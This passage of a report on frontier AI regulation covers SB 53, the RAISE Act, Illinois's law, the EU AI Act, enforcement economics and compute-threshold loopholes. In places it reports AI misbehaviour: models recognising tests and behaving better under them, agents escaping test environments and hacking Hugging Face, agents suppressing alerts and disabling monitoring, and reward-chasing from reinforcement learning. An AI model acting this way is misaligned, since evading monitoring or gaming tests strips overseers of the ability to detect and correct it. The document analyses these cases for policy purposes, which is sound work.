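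It is hard to say how much INPO has improved safety, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members to compare, and because the government also changed its own oversight after Three Mile Island. The industry's incentives were also unusually favourable to safety. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so a careful utility was unlikely to lose customers to a careless one (in the two-company model, s was small). An accident anywhere could also turn the public against every reactor (e was large).

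Newer companies have been less keen to join. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. One start-up said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these companies have never run a plant and have not yet seen the savings that INPO's older members attribute to its advice. The government was also planning fewer inspections, partly because it considered the industry's own safety culture strong. If peer pressure depends on the regulator behind it, fewer inspections could weaken peer pressure as well as government oversight.

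After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission asked whether oil companies could create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The journal thought the idea worth adapting but noted that drilling companies are more numerous, use more varied technology and have more trade secrets to protect than nuclear utilities. AI developers share the last two difficulties, and they compete for customers much harder than utilities did. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes have an outside threat behind them and often use third parties to check compliance. The White House accord has the third parties but no clear threat behind it.

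### Volkswagen's test mode

An honest inspector can still get the wrong answer if a company designs its product to pass the test. American regulators used to measure car exhaust mainly in laboratories, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised these conditions, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

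The controls mostly protected people other than the user, as a bioweapons classifier does. Drivers had no easy way to notice that the controls were off, and no reason to complain if they did.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions in 2014, after measuring diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. When regulators questioned Volkswagen, it blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted to the software that lowered emissions during tests in September 2015, because regulators had threatened its future sales by refusing to certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

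The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. The risk of such penalties had not deterred the company, probably because its managers thought discovery unlikely and did not expect the penalties to be so large. In 1998, makers of truck engines had settled similar charges in the United States for about $1 billion in total, including only $83 million in civil penalties. Deterrence depends on the penalty managers expect when they decide, so a severe punishment may do more to deter other companies than it did to deter the one punished.

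An AI company could do something similar by applying a stricter classifier to accounts it knows belong to evaluators. Even without such a plan, a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, since developers have found that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The equivalent of driving the car on the road would be to test the model through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the company when or from where.

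### What is different about AI

Cal/OSHA could visit only a small fraction of California's workplaces, but a regulator of frontier AI would have just a handful of companies to watch and could place inspectors in all of them, as bank regulators do in large banks. That would make p high for any violation an inspector could recognise, so fines could be moderate. With so few developers, however, nobody could find out whether the inspections worked by comparing 409 inspected developers with 409 others.

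AI also changes faster than any of these industries. Inspecting a nuclear plant every two years is useful because the plant runs for decades, but an AI developer may release several models between two such visits. Detailed rules would become outdated just as quickly. If a law passed in early 2025 had required the classifier design of the time, companies might have been stuck with an overhead of nearly 24%, when a newer design adds about 1%. This supports those who warn against writing technical detail into statutes, although a law can instead require a result and let a regulator update the method.

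To require a result, a regulator needs a way to measure it. Gujarat limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same instruments could check each other's readings. But there is no agreed unit for how well a model resists misuse. One skilled tester may break a classifier that another thought secure, so disagreement between evaluators does not prove that either was dishonest. Without an agreed measure, a regulator may instead check that companies have the right teams and documents, as Responsible Care did.

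The harms that worry people most are also very large, and so rare that the record couldn't show whether a law had reduced them. Injuries in California were common enough for researchers to detect a fall of 9.4%. But if each of five developers had a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophic attack, there would be one attack every 200 years on average, and a law that halved the risk would change that to one every 400 years.

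Punishment after a catastrophe would also come too late. To deter companies from taking that risk, a regulator has to detect and penalise a missing safeguard before anyone is hurt. If a company switched off its bioweapons classifier completely, the regulator could find out within days by sending unannounced test requests from ordinary accounts. Detecting subtler cuts, such as a slightly higher classifier threshold or less monitoring of agents, would take much more testing or access to the company's internal systems.

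## What frontier AI laws require and what they have changed

No American law in force requires an AI company to keep a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but all three leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the most serious risks from their models, but it also leaves the method largely to them. Whether a company could lawfully switch off its classifier therefore depends mostly on what it has promised and which document contains the promise.

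### The four laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All developers of these models must publish a short report at each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

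SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, mitigates the danger, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One of the causes the law lists is expert-level help with a biological weapon.

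New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law close to California's. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules on reporting and disclosure.

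Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which imposes most of the same duties as California's law and adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require one. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer could hardly avoid all three.

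The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to developers anywhere who sell in Europe. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out a detailed way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies covered by the Act must comply with it even if they don't sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

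| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| **Training threshold** | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| **Revenue threshold for full duties** | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
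| **Main duty** | Publish and follow own framework | Publish and follow own framework | The same, plus a yearly audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

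All three states also shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### Keeping your own promises

Legislators can make companies keep their own promises, set a standard that every company has to meet, or require approval before a release. The state laws do the first. A large developer whose framework commits it to running a classifier breaks the law if it switches the classifier off. But the developer can rewrite the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and gives the state no power to reject the justification.

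A company could thus change its framework and drop its classifier on 1 March, and tell the public on 31 March. Even this late disclosure would help rivals keep their own safeguards. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation survived if each company noticed within nine months that the other had stopped, and 30 days is well inside that limit. But the effect depends on how specific the framework is. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", the company may be able to drop a classifier without changing the framework.

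SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A company that secretly removed its classifier while telling customers it still had one would break the law even if its framework never mentioned classifiers. The law is therefore stricter about removing safeguards secretly than about removing them openly.

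Anthropic has promised in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first design. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". In February 2026 Anthropic confirmed in the policy itself that separate documents would address any legal requirements the policy doesn't cover.

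The compliance framework covers biological weapons and describes Anthropic's approach to mitigations, but how firmly it commits the company is disputed. Writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules, Gallagher finds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. If this reading is right, Anthropic could openly drop its classifiers and break only its voluntary policy.

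Gallagher sees the second document as an attempt to make as few legally binding promises as possible. A more charitable explanation is that a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has good reason to include only what it is sure it can do. Either way, a law that enforces promises companies write themselves gives them a motive to write weaker ones. If California had made the whole Responsible Scaling Policy binding, Anthropic might have cut it down to the size of the second document.

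The audits in Illinois won't solve this. The auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework and the law's procedures, and a framework that requires little is easy to follow. The law gives auditors access to unredacted documents, bans financial ties between auditor and developer, and forbids payment that depends on the result. But each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

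### Meeting a common standard

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not they have committed to do so in their own policies. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is below that level. The Code's examples of mitigations include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which is what a classifier does.

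The Code also divides the work into steps. In a sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code, the company identifies its risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and then assesses how effective its mitigations are. A developer that removed its bioweapons classifier would have to repeat these steps and show that something else kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't, it would probably be in breach. The EU now gives bioweapons classifiers their strongest legal protection, but the developer still makes the first judgement about which risks are acceptable.

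A stricter standard would take that judgement away from the company. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where an expert body overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules for company accounts. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set the required results, and competing private bodies that it licensed would work out how to achieve and test them.

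The policy writer Dean Ball defends the American approach. Gallagher reports that he sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best practice. The rapid fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers supports his argument against writing technical details into law, but it isn't evidence against a law that requires only a result.

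### Approval before release

By June 2026 Amodei wanted rules modelled on aviation, in which a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until a regulator has certified its design. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes such rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

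Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Under one of the options Anthropic describes, a government agency could then act in four situations:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
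- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards running.

The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

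This proposal is less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests, because the developer wouldn't need a certificate before releasing a model. The evaluator would review the company's latest risk report, which might be up to six months old, so a new model could reach customers before any outsider had assessed it. Amodei's essay proposes a stricter rule, under which the government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed outside testing.

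The proposal would make classifiers harder to drop, although it does not mention them. A company would have to publish a new assessment whenever it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Unlike any state law, the proposal would then let the agency act if an evaluator found the risk significant, even if the company had kept every promise in its own framework.

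Anthropic concedes that there aren't yet enough mature evaluators to support such a system. It also expects companies to look for lenient ones, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random in high-stakes cases, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. A government might also use its power to punish companies it dislikes. The proposal suggests guarding against this by making the agency go to court for its remedies, forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk, and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike.

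Approval could also be expensive. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, a 30-day review would postpone about $410 million of sales, four times the annual cost of the cheapest classifier. The federal government has so far chosen a lighter method. According to Latham & Watkins, Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

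### What the fines can deter

The state laws' fines are tiny compared with the cost of a safeguard. The imaginary developer from earlier, which spends $10 billion a year on running its models, would save $100 million a year by dropping a classifier with a 1% overhead. Even if California were certain to catch it and fine it $1 million, the developer would still be $99 million better off.

That calculation assumes a single fine, one year of savings, and no other losses for the company when it is caught. California could collect more by proving several violations, but it would need 100 to cancel the saving. New York or Illinois would need 34, because their maximum fine rises to $3 million after the first violation.

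SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each day without a promised classifier as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for a year would be $365 million, and a 27% chance of punishment would be enough to deter the company. But legislators in New York and Illinois set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register, so they evidently knew how to write a daily fine, and they didn't write one for breaking a framework.

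The EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion for this company. The expected penalty exceeds the $100 million saving once the chance of punishment passes $100 million ÷ $1.5 billion, or about 7%. The more expensive safeguards from the earlier examples need a much higher chance:

| Safeguard dropped | Saving per year | Deterred by one $1 million fine? | Chance of a $1.5 billion fine needed to deter |
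|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a 1% overhead | $100 million | No | 7% |
| Classifier with a 5% overhead | $500 million | No | 33% |
| Agent monitoring on half of computing | $1 billion | No | 67% |
| Classifier with the 2025 overhead of 23.7% | $2.37 billion | No | Not possible |

These thresholds are minimums because they assume the largest possible fine. If the Commission imposed a fifth of the maximum, the first figure would rise from 7% to 33%. It would also rise if the company saved money for several years before anyone noticed, or if it won customers by dropping the safeguard. The EU's maximum fine also depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which helps fast-growing companies. If the company's turnover had been $20 billion the year before, the maximum fine would be $600 million and the threshold about 17%.

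Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). These powers may matter more than fines. If the developer earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, a one-month suspension would cost it about $830 million in sales, and some of its European customers might not return afterward.

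The fine is only part of what a company risks under the state laws. A court ruling that it broke its own safety rules would help anyone else suing it. SB 53 also makes breaches more likely to be discovered, because it protects employees who work on the risk of safety incidents from retaliation if they report a breach to the attorney general. These effects are much harder to estimate than the fine.

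### Complaints about broken frameworks

SB 53 had its first public test five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required for models with that classification.

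Gallagher's account makes the allegation look serious. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In its defense, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the wording clear.

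OpenAI said it had complied with the law. Fortune (2026) reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He told Fortune that a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, so a company may benefit from its own vague drafting.

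A week after the OpenAI release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson said the older evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had run further tests. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google has not confirmed this.

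xAI's case is the clearest of the three, although it predates SB 53. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%.

In all three disputes, the company decided what its own rule covered. A regulator enforcing SB 53 would first have to win the argument over what the rule covered, and could then collect at most $1 million for each violation. In late 2025, the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Such staff would make the office more likely to catch a violation, but they couldn't clarify a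 company's vague promises.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 the same attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing was a public nuisance, an old legal concept for conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither claim relies on the new penalties in SB 53.

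Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

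OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

The Hugging Face attack does not fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident well. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Bonta also cites a case that fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

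The total penalty in the new suit depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, which looks even smaller than the penalties in SB 53. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion.

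Bonta is also asking for more than fines. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from risky practices, and he wants a judge to order the company to change those practices. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the order would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. If Bonta wins, a court will have used laws that don't mention AI to impose specific safeguards on a frontier developer, which SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to do.

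The suit is also evidence that a state will act against a company it profits from. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But Bonta acted after a famous incident that OpenAI itself had disclosed, so the case offers little evidence of whether a regulator would discover a missing classifier before anyone exploited the gap to do harm.

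### Investigations elsewhere

Other American authorities have relied on general powers. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, and a coalition of state attorneys general had been investigating the company since at least June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children. These actions concern users, so they do little to protect the potential victims of a biological attack.

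Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The investigations would be an early test of powers the Commission gained in August. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) adds that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption couldn't apply to a classifier on a model already on sale, so that would be a simpler case.

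### A warning from New York City

An older law on algorithms shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to help choose staff to have them audited for bias every year and post a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for job applicants.

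That is fewer than one audit for every 20 employers. The rule applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

Frontier AI laws are less exposed to this problem in one respect, because there are so few large developers that everyone would notice if one published no framework. But developers decide whether a change to a framework is material and whether an updated model is new enough to need a fresh report. Google's answers about Deep Think depended on such a decision.

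### How much the laws have changed

Most of the visible change came before the laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It cites a version of Anthropic's policy that predates SB 53. It is hard to name a large American developer that first wrote a framework because of SB 53. In the law's text, the California legislature describes such frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" and objects only that some companies' reports are inconsistent or insufficient.

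Companies also influenced the laws. Williams and Freund describe how legislators used the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, one reason it gave was that the law would formalise what it and many others already did. A law like this requires careful companies to change little, which helps to explain why some of them supported it.

The EU may have had more effect on xAI, which was slower to produce a safety framework. xAI had promised one by February 2025 but published only a draft made up largely of placeholders. It released a fuller version in August 2025, shortly after signing the Code's safety chapter and in the same month the EU's duties took effect. The timing suggests that the law helped, although xAI also faced public criticism for missing its deadline.

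SB 53 clearly caused some changes. Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. It was the first major company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Developers must now also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which no voluntary framework had required.

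Anthropic made a stronger claim for the law in December 2025, when it wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic abandoned its own promise to pause. It did so publicly and explained why at length, but nothing in SB 53 required it to keep the promise, because Anthropic had left its Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law's scope.

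It is harder to tell what caused the largest changes in safeguards during 2026. OpenAI announced its new monitoring of agents on 18 August, about four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack and 16 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. California did not serve its subpoena until October. OpenAI said it was responding to the attack, which is the most likely explanation because the attack had exposed a danger to the company itself. Fear of regulators may also have contributed, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell.

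More evidence is coming, but much of it will stay secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records law, and California will publish its first anonymised summary on or after 1 January 2027. New York's will follow from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. These summaries should show how many incidents companies report, but not how many there would have been without the laws, because the laws cover all the large American developers at once.

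The legislators who wrote the three state laws, which are among the strongest AI laws in the country, don't regard them as enough. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a verifiable agreement to slow down together. The five sponsors, from all three states, said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They added that an agreement would not replace government action. The agreement they asked for would be voluntary, and competition makes such agreements hard to keep.

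## How rules are avoided, weakened or repealed

Frontier AI laws cover models mainly according to how much computing was used to train them. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold may already miss many of the models legislators had in mind. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

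### Models below the threshold

A company can't escape California's SB 53 by splitting training into stages. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, the operations used in the original run are added to those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. If the first run takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning adds 4 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. It is unclear from the report of Kaplan's figures whether he counted the same way.

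The law doesn't mention computing used for a separate model that acts as a teacher. Suppose a company trains a very large model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps it for internal use, and then trains a smaller model on its answers with 3 × 10²⁵. Customers use the small model, but only the large one clearly counts as a frontier model. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California about this technique, called distillation, while the state was drafting its policy. It also warned that more efficient training could leave dangerous models below the computing threshold.

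A developer that has trained one frontier model stays covered, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" one, with no time limit. But most of the duties depend on whether a particular model is a frontier model. The safety framework has to cover the company's frontier models, and a report is due at release only for a frontier model. The law encourages, but does not require, reports of incidents involving smaller models. Even the ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk from frontier models.

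A large frontier developer could therefore switch off the classifier on a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without breaking SB 53, unless its framework promised to protect smaller models too. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. Lying to customers about it would still be risky, since California's general law on unfair business practices applies to models of any size.

The simplest fix is a lower threshold, such as the 10²⁵ used by the EU and in Amodei's June 2026 proposal. But a lower threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those would be well behind the frontier by then.

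A legal threshold based on a fixed number of training operations can also become too high as training methods improve. In an older forecast, CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations. If better methods alone cut the operations needed by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years. If the threshold lay between those two numbers, a developer could then release an equally dangerous model that the law didn't cover.

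Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and says regulators should update them and combine them with other measures. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without such a filter, start-ups would have to test models that nobody thinks dangerous. A developer can also estimate how much computing a model will use before training begins, but can measure the model's abilities only afterwards.

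The definition of a covered developer in California's SB 53 will need updating, and an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general do this by regulation. Legislators removed that power. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes once a year, and the legislature will have to pass a new law to adopt them.

Another fix would be to use the threshold only to decide which companies the law covers, then apply the law's duties to every model from those companies that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities. This would close the gap that Kaplan's figures show, but it would require an agreed test, which is much harder to define than a number of operations.

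### Vaguer promises

Transparency laws give companies a reason to promise less. Companies have certainly weakened their written commitments, but it is harder to show that a law caused them to.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025, before SB 53 existed, that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting a requirement it had set itself in 2023. The company had dropped the requirement in a revision, but its page listing past versions didn't highlight the change, so readers had to open a linked document showing the edits to see it. SB 53 now requires companies to announce such changes, but only changes to the framework they adopt to comply with the law. Anthropic keeps that framework separate from its main policy.

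That separation is the best evidence that a law can encourage weaker promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes it as proof that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real". Comparing the two documents gives a more mixed picture. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its voluntary policy has since dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 names all four kinds of weapon in its definition of catastrophic risk, which probably explains why the compliance framework still includes them. The law seems to have kept more dangers on the list while leaving the company free to be vague about how it will address each one.

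Two documents from one company are weak evidence of a general tendency. SB 53's yearly reviews should provide a better test, because anyone will be able to compare successive versions of the same legally required framework. If companies replace named safeguards with phrases like "appropriate measures", readers will be able to see that the commitments have weakened, though the change will still be lawful.

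The most direct remedy is for the law to set a minimum, either by requiring every developer to achieve a particular result or by requiring a regulator's approval for any change that weakens a safeguard. Mowshowitz doubts that even this would stop a determined company. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

### Rules that restrain the wrong thing

Legislators may choose the wrong minimum standard. Amodei warns about effort wasted on "safety theater" and on the rigid lines in Anthropic's own early policy. He adds that pointless tests would make safety laws look silly, and that the backlash could eliminate useful rules as well.

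A recent proposal shows how easily a sensible measure can miss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and base common safety limits on it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure means a better model. Kaplan replied by setting OpenAI's published losses beside scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

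| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and leaves the loss unchanged. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals if it is badly designed. Such a limit might therefore make models more dangerous.

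The measure may still be useful alongside others. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for tracking progress, but notes that companies' losses are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they are also harder to write into a statute.

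SB 53's incident reporting requirement already looks badly targeted. Legislators responded to objections by narrowing several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which is largely why the break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition so poorly. Reports of near misses are often the most useful ones a safety regulator receives, because they arrive before anyone has died.

Amodei originally proposed starting with transparency and tightening the rules later, which protects against silly rules but delays stricter ones. Legislators could instead write a broad duty into the statute and leave the details to a regulator, but that works only if they give the regulator the power to revise those details, which California withheld.

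### Laws that stop at the border

A large American developer can't easily avoid the laws of California, New York and Illinois, because too many of its customers are there, but a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can. California's SB 53 counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so it formally applies to such a release, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or money in the United States.

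Downloadable models also escape the rules in a second way. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can leave out the bioweapons classifier. Someone who then modifies the model slightly is unlikely to count as a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition covers only those who have used, or intend to use, the full amount of computing. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, addressed modified models directly. A version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but not someone who used far less computing to remove a model's refusals.

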